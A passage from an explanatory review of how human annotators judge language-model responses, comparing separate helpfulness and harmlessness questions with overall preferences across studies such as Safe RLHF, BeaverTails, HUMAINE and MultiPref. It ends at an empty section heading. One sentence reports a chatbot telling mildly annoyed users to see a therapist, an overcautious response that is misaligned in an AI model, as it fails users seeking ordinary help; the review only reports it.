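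In a later study, *Random error reduction in analytic hierarchies*, Morera and Budescu (2001) estimated random error as Ravinder had, and compared the technique with a version that asks for overall judgements. This time, the decomposed judgements were more consistent. So even with graded comparisons, decomposition reduced random error in one study but did not make rankings more stable in another.

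### The method people preferred

The most direct tests of whether people prefer separate or overall judgements are three experiments reported in *Assessing the merits and faults of holistic and disaggregated judgments* (Arkes, González-Vallejo and colleagues, 2010). Participants evaluated colleges in two experiments and job applicants in the third, giving overall ratings and also rating each characteristic separately. In all three, they preferred the overall ratings, which the researchers considered statistically inferior. This suggests that separate questions didn't feel easier, since people would presumably have liked them better if they had.

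That verdict is based on two comparisons from the college experiments. In the first, scores built from the separate ratings tracked the colleges' four characteristics more closely than the overall ratings did. This is almost guaranteed, since adding up ratings of four characteristics gives a total that depends on them. The second comparison, which is more informative, used participants' own choices between pairs of colleges. The separate ratings matched those choices better than the overall ratings did with 10 colleges but not with 60.

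Arkes and colleagues proposed a "gamesmanship" hypothesis to explain why people would prefer the worse method. They suggested that overall ratings make it easier to use appealing but illegitimate criteria. For example, someone hiring a colleague could favour an applicant for a shared hobby without having to enter a score for it.

They tested this hypothesis with the job applicants. If it is right, separate ratings should make it harder for irrelevant characteristics to influence the result. Separate ratings generally produced a sharper distinction between the most and least relevant characteristics, which supports the idea that overall ratings give people room to use the wrong criteria. This result doesn't show that people prefer overall ratings for that reason, because irrelevant details can influence a judgement without the judge intending it. Arkes and Dent describe a study of 81 British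 magistrates whose bail decisions corresponded poorly to the factors they thought they were using.

Arkes and Dent also suggest a less suspicious motive, which is wanting control over the result. Once people have rated each quality, a formula determines the result, and they may not like it. An annotator has little to gain from hiding a bias towards one chatbot response, but could well be annoyed if the response they thought was worse won. Another, simpler explanation is that an overall rating requires one answer instead of four.

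Hal Arkes's work with the US National Science Foundation shows how collecting both kinds of rating can expose hidden criteria. Four reviewers of doctoral research proposals rated each proposal overall and on four official criteria. The criterion ratings largely accounted for three reviewers' overall ratings but explained much less of the fourth's, so that reviewer was either applying the criteria inconsistently or using others. The theory criterion had no significant effect on any reviewer's overall rating. A developer could use the same analysis to find out whether annotators' overall preferences mostly reflect helpfulness, harmlessness or something else.

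### Comparing whole essays

Some education researchers have moved from separate ratings to overall comparisons. Examiners traditionally score an essay on several criteria. In *comparative judgement*, they see two essays side by side and choose the better one, often with little or no training. A statistical model similar to Bradley–Terry then turns many of these choices into a score for each essay.

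The theoretical case for this comes partly from doubts about criteria. In a keynote talk, the education researcher Royce Sadler argued that marking by criteria fixed in advance has weak theoretical support and often leads to unsound judgements. The alternative is to judge the work as a whole and explain the judgement afterwards. On this view, a list of criteria can miss whatever makes a particular essay good, which is the missing-quality problem again. Sievers (2023) notes in *How Reliable is Performance-Based Assessment?* that education researchers still disagree about whether overall or criterion-by-criterion marking is more reliable.

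A project in Austria comes closest to the choice that developers face, because the same judges compared the same texts both ways. *Exploring the scoring validity of holistic and dimension-based Comparative Judgements*, by Sickinger, Pill and Brunfaut, reports that 27 judges evaluated 300 short texts that Year 8 pupils had written in English as a foreign language. The judges chose the better text overall and, in separate sessions, the better one on task achievement, coherence and cohesion, grammar, or vocabulary. They also rated the texts in the conventional way.

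Both kinds of comparison were reliable. *An exploration of comparative judgement for evaluating writing performances*, a thesis from the project, reports a reliability of at least 0.89 for every comparison session. Sickinger, Brunfaut and Pill (2025) found that teachers were more reliable and decided faster when comparing than when rating, though some preferred the rating method they already knew.

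Expertise may not be essential for judging essays as a whole. In *Comparative judgement for L2 writing assessment*, Thwaites, Vandeweerd and Paquot (2023) had novices compare whole essays by language learners. The novices' results were highly reliable and correlated strongly with experts' results and with earlier criteria-based scores.

These figures show that people can compare complex texts overall and produce reliable scores. They don't show that two judges would usually agree about a particular pair, because each score combines many judgements. *Judging GCSE English* (Wheadon, 2018) recommends ten judgements per essay, or 1,200 for 120 pupils. Since each judgement involves two essays, the average essay appears in 20. By the standard formula for averaging, a score based on 20 readings can have a reliability of 0.89 even if a single reading has a reliability of only 0.29. Benton and Gallacher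 raise this issue in the title of their paper, *Is comparative judgement just a quick form of multiple marking?* Preference datasets often have only one or a few labels per pair, so they benefit much less from averaging.

The Austrian texts may also have been easier to compare than many pairs of model responses. The testing institute chose them to cover all eight score bands on each of the four qualities, and software paired them at random, so many pairs would have matched a strong text with a weak one. Grammar and vocabulary also tend to improve together as pupils learn a language, so there may have been few conflict pairs. The earlier model predicts a gain from separate questions only on those pairs.

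The clearest figure on time comes from No More Marking, a company that sells comparative judgement software. Its *How long does it take to assess one class's essays* says that the method can halve teachers' workload compared with traditional marking. The saving, if accurate, comes from replacing ratings with comparisons, and doesn't apply to comparing essays on each quality separately. If each of four qualities needed its own ten judgements per essay, the 120 pupils would require 4,800 judgements instead of 1,200. Some of those might be quicker, but on average they would have to take a quarter of the time for the total to stay the same.

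Judges have mixed feelings about the methods. Walland (2022), in *Judges’ views on pairwise Comparative Judgement and Rank Ordering*, quotes an examiner who found it "a liberating experience to use gut-reaction and professional judgement" when comparing whole essays. In an earlier study that Sickinger and colleagues discuss, some judges found it "cognitively challenging" to compare pupils' writing with standard examples on two separate qualities. But the Austrian teachers who preferred ratings favoured separate criteria, even though teachers were generally slower and less reliable when rating. People's preference for either method is a poor guide to its reliability, and may depend a lot on what they are used to.

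### From ratings to comparisons

The rating studies probably overstate how much annotators would gain from separate comparisons, partly because ratings contain errors that comparisons mostly avoid. A strict rater's 5 may mean the same as a generous rater's 7, and a person's standards can drift during a long session. Averaging several ratings removes some of the random drift. When a person chooses directly between two responses, they apply the same standard to both at the same moment, so asking separate questions would remove less error.

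The college experiments tentatively support this. With 10 colleges, participants' overall choices between pairs agreed better with their separate ratings than with their overall ratings, so overall comparisons may reflect the individual qualities more faithfully than overall ratings do. If so, the weaknesses of overall ratings are a poor guide to how annotators compare responses.

A more basic problem is that plain choices can't be averaged the way ratings can. Suppose an annotator says that response A is more helpful and response B is safer. Each response gets one vote, and the votes don't show which difference is larger. A formula for combining them can use only the objectives' weights, so the response that is better on the more heavily weighted objective wins every pair where the two objectives conflict, however small its advantage. The Analytic Hierarchy Process avoids this by asking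 how strongly people favour each option, and annotators could give the same information on a graded scale. Without it, a developer can't count on errors cancelling out within a single pair.

The benefit of shared weights should carry over better from rating to choosing, because annotators who weight the objectives differently can disagree in either task. This fits the earlier model's prediction that annotators agree more on separate questions. Dai and colleagues tested that prediction on model responses.

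## Agreement between annotators of model responses

The experiment by Dai and colleagues grew out of an annotation project that had started badly. In 2023 a team at Peking University wanted labels for responses that Alpaca-7B, a small language model, had written to provocative questions, such as how to steal from a grocery store without getting caught. The 70 annotators, picked by a labelling company from about 200 candidates, had each matched the researchers' labels at least 90% of the time on a qualifying test. *BeaverTails* (Ji, Liu and colleagues, 2023) describes what went wrong and how the team changed the task.

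### From one stage to two

For the first two weeks, annotators did the whole task at once, judging whether each response was safe and then ranking the responses to a question by helpfulness and by harmlessness. The researchers checked at least 10% of the labels in every batch and accepted the batch only if they agreed with at least 90% of those labels. The researchers rejected every batch in those two weeks.

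The main trouble was that annotators and researchers had different ideas of a harmless response to a harmful question. They disagreed about whether a factual error makes a response harmful, and about how a chatbot should handle sensitive subjects such as gun control. The team then split the work into two stages:

1. An annotator reads a question together with one response and checks the two against 14 categories of harm. The response counts as safe only if it poses no risk in any category.
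2. Annotators see several responses to the same question, each with its safety label, and rank them once by helpfulness and once by harmlessness. In the harmlessness ranking, every safe response must come above every unsafe one. Annotators can flag a safety label that they think is wrong.

The 14 categories are hate speech, discrimination, violence, financial and property crime, privacy violation, drugs and weapons, non-violent unethical behaviour, sexual content, controversial topics, terrorism and organised crime, self-harm, animal abuse, child abuse, and misinformation about ethics, law and safety.

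The guidelines also settled the disagreement over whether factual errors make a response unsafe. In one example, a user asks what happened on January 6th and the response describes a Ukrainian election. Annotators were told to label this response safe because the error has nothing to do with safety, law or morality. But a response that tells someone 4,000 mg of salt is safe to eat counts as unsafe.

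According to Ji and colleagues, the two-stage task raised agreement between annotators and researchers by about 15% in quality checks. Over two months, agreement rose from 60–70% to around 90%. They credit much of this rise to replacing a rigid standard with a series of yes-or-no questions. However, the annotators also gained practice during that time, and the company and the researchers discussed problem cases almost daily.

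Annotators had ranked responses on both helpfulness and harmlessness from the beginning. The new procedure broke harmlessness into smaller questions, so the improvement doesn't show that asking about helpfulness and harmlessness separately works better than asking one overall question.

### Two questions or one

Dai and colleagues took the responses from their first round of data collection, which annotators had already labelled for helpfulness and harmlessness, and collected a second set of labels in which annotators gave only an overall preference. Two annotators agreed 69.00% of the time on helpfulness and 66.53% on harmlessness, but only 61.65% on overall preference.

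This is the most direct evidence that separate questions are easier, at least as measured by agreement. Annotators judged the same responses and gave preferences in both conditions, which avoids the main problem with applying the rating studies to preference data.

In quality checks, the researchers also agreed with fewer of the overall labels (under 80% on average) than of the separate ones (at least 90%). This second result is less convincing. The team accepted batches of separate labels only if they reached 90% agreement, which partly explains the higher figure. The annotators had also trained for the separate questions and passed a test on the researchers' standards.

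### From agreement to accuracy

A gap of five to seven points in agreement is hard to picture, so it helps to translate it into errors. Suppose that every pair has a right answer and that each annotator finds it with probability $p$, independently of the others. Two annotators agree if both are right or both are wrong, so if $a$ is the agreement rate,

$$p^2 + (1-p)^2 = a, \qquad p = \frac{1+\sqrt{2a-1}}{2}$$

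| Question | Agreement rate | Accuracy if all pairs are equally hard | Accuracy if pairs are either obvious or a coin flip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 69.00% | 81% | 69% |
| Harmlessness | 66.53% | 79% | 67% |
| Overall | 61.65% | 74% | 62% |

The simple model assumes that every pair is equally hard, and on that assumption about one overall label in four is wrong, compared with about one in five for the separate questions. The last column assumes instead that annotators always get some pairs right and guess on the rest, in which case their accuracy is no higher than their agreement rate. Real annotators are probably somewhere in between.

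The researchers' approval rates are inconsistent with these estimates. If annotators matched the researchers 90% of the time and made independent errors, they would match one another 82% of the time, far more often than they did. Perhaps researchers who review an existing label tend to approve it when the responses are close.

A bigger difficulty is that a conflict pair may have no right answer overall. In the earlier worked example, annotators with opposite priorities agreed on the conflict pair 50% of the time. The formula converts this to 50% accuracy, the same as guessing, even though each annotator chose the response that suited their own priorities 73% of the time.

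The 74% estimate for the overall question is therefore ambiguous. Annotators may have made more mistakes when they had to weigh help against harm, or they may have had different priorities.

Two further measurements would help tell these explanations apart. The separate labels show which pairs were conflict pairs, so Dai and colleagues could have compared overall agreement on those pairs with agreement on the rest. If weighing was the problem, the gap should be concentrated in the conflict pairs. They could also have asked annotators to judge some pairs twice, since different priorities wouldn't make annotators contradict their own earlier judgments.

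### Other explanations for the gap

Dai and colleagues didn't report how long either version of the task took or how difficult annotators found it. Early discussions with the labelling company suggested that the separate questions might be harder, because annotators could struggle to understand "artificially decoupled preference dimensions". The team therefore wrote one guide to the harm categories and another explaining how ranking by helpfulness differs from ranking by harmlessness. They mention no equivalent guide to the overall question. Advice on how to weigh help against harm might have closed part of the gap in agreement.

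Researchers could measure effort by recording how annotators read pairs of responses. *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025) did this and found that annotators who went back and forth between the two responses at least twice disagreed with each other more often, and interpreted this as a sign of indecision. Counting how often annotators go back and forth under both questionnaires would show whether the overall question makes them do it more.

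In *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (Hwang, Naik and colleagues, 2026), experts ranked three long research reports at a time. An overall ranking took 45–50 minutes. When the experts also judged each report's relevance, coverage and citations, the task took 90 minutes. Much of the extra time probably went on checking citations, so the result is weak evidence of how much longer annotators would take to judge a chatbot response's helpfulness and harmlessness separately.

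The agreement rates in Safe RLHF are also not corrected for chance, but this probably matters less. If chance agreement was about 50% for every question, the kappas would be 0.38 for helpfulness, 0.33 for harmlessness and 0.23 overall, which is the same order as the raw rates.

The safety labels are a more serious complication. The BeaverTails rule fixes the answer on harmlessness for any pair with one safe and one unsafe response. If a quarter of the pairs were like this and all annotators worked from the same safety labels, they would automatically agree on those pairs, and the reported 66.53% would imply agreement of only 55% on the others.

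That rule can't explain the result for helpfulness, where the gain was larger. But annotators who have already recorded that a response is dangerous may find it easier to ignore the danger when they judge how helpful it is. If so, some of the benefit came from the safety stage, and developers might also get it by using that stage before an overall question. Dai and colleagues say they kept the rest of the procedure the same, but they don't say whether the annotators who gave overall preferences also went through the safety stage.

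The second BeaverTails release, a larger set of labels from the same project, gives another reason for caution. Across its roughly 334,000 annotated question–response pairs, annotators agreed 62.39% of the time on helpfulness and 60.91% on harmlessness. These rates for separate questions are almost the same as the 61.65% that Dai and colleagues found for the overall question. The two sets contain different responses, so this doesn't contradict the experiment. But agreement on the same question varied by about six points between two datasets from one team, as much as it varied between questions in the experiment.

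The result might also be specific to its setting. All the annotators came from one company, and many of the prompts were attempts to provoke harmful behaviour. On the team's evaluation prompts, annotators judged 53% of Alpaca-7B's responses harmful, compared with 2.45% for the model that Dai and colleagues trained for three rounds on the separate labels. A model that rarely gives dangerous instructions will produce fewer pairs like the serial-killer example. Its conflict pairs are more likely to contrast a cautious response with a slightly fuller one, and the gap between the questionnaires could be smaller or larger for those pairs.

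### The search for a replication

As of late 2026, no independent group seems to have repeated the experiment. For *PKU-SafeRLHF*, Ji and colleagues collected both separate and overall preferences on the same question–response pairs, as a replication would require. However, that work comes from the same university as the original experiment, and it mainly compares models trained on the two kinds of label. Agreement rates from another team would be useful.

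Some recent studies ask separate questions without an overall one. In *SHARD*, Manoranjan, Gupta and colleagues (2026) had people compare 50 pairs of responses on helpfulness and harmlessness to check an AI judge. The judge matched the majority vote on 75.5% of the helpfulness comparisons and 81.6% of the harmlessness ones. These figures measure the judge's agreement with the majority, and individual annotators could have disagreed with one another a good deal more.

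*Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026) is the closest thing to a replication. In it, seven students of English or psychology compared 60 pairs of short stories written by language models. For each pair, they chose the better story on authenticity, empathy, engagement, emotional effect and narrative complexity, and also gave an overall preference. They couldn't declare a tie.

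Agreement on the overall preference was 51.9%, lower than on any of the five qualities. Dai and colleagues found a difference in the same direction, but the margin here was tiny. Agreement was 52.1% on narrative complexity, between 52% and 55% on three other qualities, and 59.2% on empathy. After correcting for chance, agreement was higher on the overall preference (kappa 0.035) than on narrative complexity (0.016). With 60 pairs, differences this small could easily be accidental.

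The study attributes much of the disagreement to readers weighting the qualities differently, and some evidence supports this. Two readers' overall choices depended relatively heavily on engagement and authenticity, while two others gave substantial weight to most of the qualities. Six of the seven readers made overall choices that matched their choices on at least one quality fairly well, so they probably weren't choosing at random.

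But different weights can't be the whole explanation, because agreement on nearly all the separate questions was close to chance. If readers had differed only in how much each quality should count, that agreement would have been high. They evidently disagreed about which story was more authentic or more engaging, even before weighing those qualities.

The design may also have hidden a real difference between the questions. The stories in each pair came from capable models and were often close in quality, which left little for readers to agree about. Because each reader answered all six questions about a pair together, thinking about the separate qualities could also have influenced the overall choice. Giving the overall question to a separate group would avoid this.

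### Agreement in other preference data

Several other papers report agreement or consistency figures for preference data without comparing two questionnaires. *Same Words, Different Judgments* (Broukhim, Weibel and Jolly, 2026) cites a 63% agreement rate for Anthropic's 2022 helpfulness and harmlessness data. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) calculates a weighted kappa, which penalises large disagreements more than small ones, for two later datasets, MultiPref and HelpSteer2. The table also includes the repeat rate from *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, mentioned earlier.

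| Data | Published figure | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| Safe RLHF, overall question | 61.65% agreement | Gave one preference covering help and harm |
| Anthropic, 2022 | 63% agreement | Chose the more helpful response in some conversations and the more harmful one in others |
| MultiPref | Weighted kappa of 0.268 | Compared two responses, with ties and a choice of slight or strong preference |
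| HelpSteer2 | Weighted kappa of 0.389 | Scored each response from 1 to 5 for overall helpfulness |
| *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* | 68% repeated choices | Compared responses to their own questions, then did so again |

These figures measure different things, so ranking them wouldn't show, for example, that HelpSteer2's annotators were more reliable than MultiPref's. The 68% measures consistency, not agreement between people. The 63% isn't strictly a figure for overall preferences, because Anthropic's annotators judged one objective at a time.

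The HelpSteer2 figure comes from scores, which Zhang and colleagues converted into preferences by subtracting one response's score from the other's. Using scores instead of direct comparisons can affect agreement considerably. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), experts judged the same images by comparing them and by scoring them. They agreed more closely when comparing in 14 of 15 groups of judgements, with the largest advantage for overall quality and the smallest for the use of colour. The large gain for overall quality supports the earlier suspicion that studies using ratings exaggerate the weakness of overall judgements.

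How ties are counted can also change the agreement rate greatly. In the study of research reports, experts agreed 55.0% of the time when a tie from one expert and a preference from the other counted as a disagreement. When Hwang and colleagues gave those cases half credit, the rate rose to 82.9%.

The reliability of a label also depends on how many people contribute to it. Broukhim and colleagues had people rate pairs of written responses and calculated how reliably the ratings distinguished one response from another, on a scale where 1 is perfect. Reliability was 0.24 for a single rater and 0.74 for the average of about nine. They warn against comparing simple agreement percentages across studies, partly because those percentages don't show how much extra raters would help.

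Agreement also depends on which responses people compare. Hwang and colleagues found much higher agreement when they limited the comparison to three systems of clearly different quality. A developer who wants to know whether it works better to ask about one objective at a time or overall therefore has to ask both questions about the same pairs.

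## Where per-objective judgements are hard too

At least one large project, HUMAINE, has asked people to judge the same responses both one objective at a time and overall. Its 23,404 participants in the US and UK compared 28 language models. Each participant chose a topic and sent the same messages to two unnamed models side by side. After at least three rounds, they picked the better model, or called a tie, on four qualities and overall.

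Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026) reported in *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* that people found it harder to name a winner on one quality than overall. If separate questions were easier, we would presumably see the reverse.

### When most comparisons are ties

| Question | Share of ties |
|---|---|
| Trust, ethics and safety | 65% |
| Core task performance and reasoning | 32–39%, depending on age group |
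| Communication style | 17–20%, depending on age group |
| Overall winner | 10% |

A tie can mean that a participant correctly saw no difference between the models, or that they couldn't tell which was better. Petrova and colleagues suggest both explanations for the 65%. The models may have become equally safe, or ordinary conversations may give people too little evidence to judge safety.

About 72% of the conversations were requests for information, and popular subjects included sport, technology and cooking. Two explanations of the offside rule are unlikely to differ in ethics, so a tie is the right answer. But health was the most common subject, at 13%, and which model is more trustworthy could matter a good deal there. Participants may have been unable to judge that without checking the medical claims.

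The researchers also used an algorithm that favoured pairs of models whose result was hardest to predict. This is an efficient way to rank models, but it probably raised the tie rate on every question.

The low tie rate for the overall winner isn't very surprising, because a difference on any quality can break an overall tie. Someone who sees no difference in safety but prefers one model's tone can still pick a winner. If ties on the three qualities in the table were independent, only about 4% of comparisons would be ties on all three. So the 10% figure doesn't show that participants found the overall question easier.

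Nor does the statistical model behind HUMAINE's rankings settle the matter. It extends the Bradley–Terry model with a term for ties:

$$P(\text{tie}) = \frac{\nu}{e^{\eta} + e^{-\eta} + \nu}$$

Here $\eta$ is one model's advantage over the other, and $\nu$ is a question's general tendency to produce ties. For two evenly matched models, a $\nu$ of 3.7 gives 65% ties and a $\nu$ of 0.22 gives 10%. A high $\nu$ is consistent with both explanations because it only describes how often people call a tie.

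A better test would have several people judge the same pair. If the reported ties are accurate, people should largely agree about which pairs are tied. This test isn't possible with HUMAINE's data because every participant had a different conversation.

Ties matter even more when an interface doesn't allow them, because annotators then have to guess. Suppose two annotators agree 79% of the time when there is a real difference, as in the earlier worked example, and 50% of the time when there isn't. With HUMAINE's tie rates, forced choices would produce 60% agreement on the trust question and 76% on the overall question. The trust question would look much less reliable, even if people were equally good at answering both.

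People answer questions even when they have little to go on. Ghafouri and colleagues found an annotator who scored the same reply to "Hello" three times, giving it 10, 50 and 100 out of 100. They also note that opinion survey results change dramatically when researchers add an "I don't know" option. Annotation interfaces could offer "no difference" and "can't tell" as separate answers, which would show developers how often annotators choose a tie because the comparison is too hard.

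As a remedy, Petrova and colleagues propose testing safety in specialised scenarios, such as sensitive topics or requests for high-stakes advice. Dai and colleagues similarly used provocative prompts for *Safe RLHF*. Such prompts should produce fewer ties, but the results may not carry over to ordinary conversations.

Developers can also keep ties as training data, and *TODO* (2024) proposes a method for doing so. It reports that 29.4% of comparisons in one dataset from Chatbot Arena, a public site for comparing models, were ties. That is nearly three times HUMAINE's overall rate, so annotators don't always pick a winner even when they judge responses overall.

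### The halo effect

HUMAINE's four qualities came from a pilot study in which 514 people each completed six everyday tasks, such as planning a week's meals, using a different model for each task. They rated each experience on 30 scales, including accuracy, tone, flexibility and transparency. The researchers then used factor analysis, a method for finding groups of ratings that rise and fall together, and settled on four groups.

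They had first tried to keep five, but the estimated correlation between task effectiveness and reasoning was 1.006, above the maximum possible value of 1, which indicated that the two couldn't be separated using the ratings. Petrova and colleagues concluded that participants "do not seem to make fine-grained distinctions" between many of the aspects.

The ratings within each group were also very similar. A standard measure of this is Cronbach's alpha, which for $k$ ratings with an average correlation of $\bar r$ is roughly

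$$\alpha = \frac{k\bar r}{1+(k-1)\bar r}$$

The eight ratings of core task performance had an alpha of 0.969, which implies an average correlation of about 0.80 between ratings. The eight ratings of trust, ethics and safety had an alpha of 0.925, implying an average correlation of about 0.61.

One possible cause is the halo effect, mentioned earlier in the discussion of essay marking. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (2024) traces the idea to the psychologist Edward Thorndike's work in 1920 and says the effect can occur even when people have enough information to judge the attributes independently. An annotator who likes a well-written response might therefore mark it as more accurate.

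Scores for different qualities can be highly correlated even when annotators don't confuse them, because models that reason well also tend to complete tasks well, and a generous rater gives high scores on everything. Direct comparisons would remove the effect of generosity, so the pilot probably overstates how much people confuse the qualities when comparing responses.

A more convincing test needs a quality that shouldn't differ between two responses. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) created such cases in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* by pairing a model's response to a prompt with its response to a different prompt, so a request for a product description might be answered with a recipe. The misplaced response should score badly on relevance, but it is no more likely to contain false statements. The researchers told annotators to judge factual accuracy regardless of the request.

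Annotators rightly marked the misplaced responses as less relevant. They also marked them as less factual and more self-contradictory, which suggests they had formed a poor opinion of the responses and expected more errors. They did not mark these responses down for repetition, formatting or refusing to answer.

One group of annotators marked errors and another rated overall quality. The halo effect appeared in the first group even though nobody had asked them to judge overall quality, so using a separate group for the overall question may not prevent it.

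In a second experiment, Hosking and colleagues instructed models to answer either cautiously or authoritatively. They checked some of the responses themselves and compared their findings with crowdworkers' findings. The crowdworkers generally missed factual errors, and missed more in assertive responses. They also reported more errors in cautious responses than in ordinary ones, whereas the researchers found fewer. The cautious responses tended to be shorter, so they made fewer claims that could be wrong.

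The researchers' own judgements are an imperfect standard, since they knew what they were testing. The experiments also used yes-or-no labels for each response rather than comparisons, but an annotator comparing a confident response with a hesitant one could easily make the same mistake.

The models in these experiments date from 2023. Newer models write more fluently, which could make the problem worse. *Plausibility as Failure* (2025) found that evaluators became less able to recognise errors as answers became more plausible and fluent.

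Asking annotators about accuracy can be worthwhile even when their answers are biased. Hosking and colleagues found that refusals lowered overall ratings the most and factual errors much less, so a developer who collected only overall ratings would learn little about accuracy.

HUMAINE also provides evidence that the halo effect has limits, and that participants did not simply repeat their overall verdict on every question. Ties were more common on trust than overall, and model rankings differed between objectives. Grok 3 came second on core task performance and eighth on communication style, while Magistral Medium came second on how smoothly it interacted and twelfth on trust.

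Hosking and colleagues suggest precise instructions, several examples and trained annotators as partial remedies. To judge accuracy, annotators probably also need time to check claims. Their chance-corrected agreement was 0.64 on factual errors and 0.94 on refusals, which they can spot without looking anything up.

### Words with several meanings

Separate questions work best when annotators understand them the same way. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that "helpful" can mean informative to one annotator, emotionally supportive to another and actionable to a third.

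Suppose a user writes that they have just lost their job. Response A is sympathetic, and response B explains how to claim unemployment benefits. An annotator who looks for support says A is more helpful, and one who looks for practical steps says B. Both answer honestly, and neither finds the question difficult.

Asking them again wouldn't reveal the problem. If each annotator chooses the response that fits their own definition 95% of the time, each will repeat an earlier choice about 90% of the time:

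$$0.95^2 + 0.05^2 \approx 0.90$$

But they will agree with each other only about 10% of the time:

$$2 \times 0.95 \times 0.05 \approx 0.10$$

Both annotators would get excellent scores on a test–retest check. The low agreement between them would show that something was wrong, but a real difference in values could equally cause it.

Repeated questions do reveal another problem with separate judgements, which is that people can be inconsistent even about a single objective, at least when they give ratings. In the harm ratings mentioned earlier, Ghafouri and colleagues found three pairs of prompts with the same meaning but different wording. An annotator's two ratings differed by more than 30 points out of 100 in 16.7% of cases. One person gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls and 0 to another version of the same request.

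Ghafouri and colleagues recommend other methods for finding out whether annotators define a word differently. One is *differential item functioning*, a technique from educational testing that looks for questions that work differently for different groups. For example, if nurses and engineers agree about the accuracy and tone of responses but consistently disagree about helpfulness, they may define helpfulness differently. Researchers can also compare how ratings cluster in each group, or interview annotators about what they thought a question meant.

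How a developer should respond to disagreement between annotators depends on its cause. If annotators have different values, it may make sense to train models that adapt to different users. If they define the objective differently, the developer should rewrite the question, as the BeaverTails team did for "harmless".

Differences in length create a similar ambiguity. Zhang and colleagues describe a pair of responses to a user who asks whether a gold or silver necklace makes a better gift. One response goes through the things to consider in 356 words, and the other says in 53 words that it depends on the person. Either could be called more helpful. Zhang and colleagues attributed 38% of the disagreements they sampled from the MultiPref dataset at least partly to the length or level of detail of the responses. In 20%, the prompt was open to more than one interpretation.

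Replacing "helpful" with narrower questions about accuracy, completeness and brevity may add work without adding much information. The HUMAINE pilot suggests that people may not distinguish between many narrow qualities. Written definitions, like those in the *PKU-SafeRLHF* guidelines, avoid this problem.

### Disagreement that remains

MultiPref allows a more detailed comparison of people's separate and overall judgements of the same response pairs. It contains 10,461 pairs for 5,323 prompts. Two crowdworkers and two domain experts independently judged each pair on helpfulness, truthfulness, harmlessness and overall preference, according to *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025). Zhang and colleagues count 189 annotators, while Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues count 227 in *ResponseRank* (2025).

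Zhang and colleagues found that annotators favoured different responses in about 39% of the dataset, not counting pairs where everyone had at most a slight preference.

*When Rubrics Do Not Decide* (Pan, Xia and colleagues, 2026) tested how well the separate labels predict an annotator's overall choice. It used only cases where the labels rated one response at least as good on all three objectives and better on at least one (Pareto dominance), and predicted that the annotator would prefer that response overall.

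They then replaced the annotator's separate labels with the average of the other three annotators' labels, and tried to predict the same overall choice. They also tried using the labels of just one other annotator. Each column in the table covers a fixed set of cases in which all the labels tested gave a prediction and the annotator had an overall preference.

| Source of the separate labels | Wrong predictions in 2,707 cases | Wrong predictions in 2,175 cases |
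|---|---|---|
| The same annotator | 16 (0.6%) | 12 (0.6%) |
| Average of the other three | 780 (28.8%) | 590 (27.1%) |
| One other annotator | Not tested | 651 (29.9%) |

Averaging can't explain the difference, because a single annotator's labels did about as badly as averaged ones. Using annotators' own labels lowered the error rate for 73 of the 80 people in the analysis and left it unchanged for the other seven.

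HUMAINE's participants were similarly self-consistent. Pan and colleagues found that when participants' separate judgements favoured one model under the same rule, their overall choice favoured the other in only 0.9% of cases.

The most natural reading is that each annotator judges coherently. Someone who thinks response A is more helpful, and no worse on truthfulness or harmlessness, has good reason to prefer A. Other people's labels predict that preference poorly because those people see the responses differently.

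On this reading, annotators' different priorities explain little of their disagreement. When one response dominates the other, it wins however the objectives are weighted. So if two annotators pick opposite winners in such a case, they must disagree about how the responses compare on at least one objective. Asking about each objective separately would not remove that disagreement.

But annotators could also have formed an overall impression and then fitted the separate labels to it. This would produce the same 0.6%, and annotators' priorities could still affect the labels. For example, an annotator who cares a lot about caution might prefer a refusal and then also mark it as more helpful. The developer would receive a helpfulness label that partly reflects a judgement about safety, so giving helpfulness more weight later would not have the intended effect.

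The substitution experiment can't distinguish these readings. If nearly all annotators' separate labels match their overall choices, substituting another annotator's labels is almost the same as substituting that annotator's overall choice. The error of about 30% would then mostly measure how often two annotators disagree about which response is better overall, whether they made the separate judgements or the overall one first.

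If annotators usually rated responses as tied on truthfulness and harmlessness, the more helpful response would automatically dominate, and the low error rate would mainly show that people prefer responses they find helpful.

All three explanations have to account for how rarely people reported conflicts. In Pan and colleagues' main MultiPref sample, annotators' own labels showed one response dominating in 93% of the 3,515 cases where they had an overall preference. Judging from the published counts, between 10% and 22% of comparisons in HUMAINE were conflict pairs. By contrast, the two reward models described earlier ranked 74% of pairs in opposite orders. The datasets and objectives differ, but the gap supports the earlier suggestion that people who can call a tie report fewer conflicts.

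If these low rates are accurate, separate questions have less room to improve agreement than they did in *Safe RLHF*. But if annotators are hiding conflicts by fitting their labels to an overall impression, conflict pairs are more common than these rates suggest.

Researchers could test whether annotators judge truthfulness separately from writing quality. They could add a false statement to the better-written of two responses and see whether annotators still call it more truthful. If annotators notice the error and mark the response down only on truthfulness, researchers can put more trust in their separate labels. The misplaced responses in Hosking and colleagues' experiment suggest that at least some annotators would fail this test.

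Until someone runs such a test, developers can at least avoid treating every label as equally certain. Kaufmann and colleagues trained a reward model on MultiPref's overall preferences, treating a preference as stronger when more of the four annotators shared it. The model scored 3 percentage points higher on a separate benchmark than a standard Bradley–Terry model. Using annotators' response times instead of their agreement didn't help, possibly because each time also covered the separate labels and written justifications. That overlap also means the times can't show whether the overall question took more effort than the others.

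## Ways to collect per-objective data, and what they cost

A developer who wants separate labels for helpfulness and harmlessness has to decide who judges which responses, what else to ask the annotators, and in what order. Some of these decisions affect only the price, but others change the labels, and one of those contributed to a chatbot telling mildly annoyed users to see a therapist.

| Approach | What an annotator sees | What the developer stores |
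|---|---|---|
| Different prompts for each objective | Two responses and one question, about the objective for that conversation | One choice per pair |
| Several labels per pair | Two responses and a question about each objective | One choice per objective |
| Separate questions plus an overall one | The same, with an overall question before or after | One choice per objective and one overall |
| Ratings, then a preference | Each response to score on several qualities, then both to compare | A score per quality for each response, and one preference |
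| Criteria written for each prompt | Two responses and a criterion that fits the prompt | The criterion and one choice |

### Different prompts for each objective

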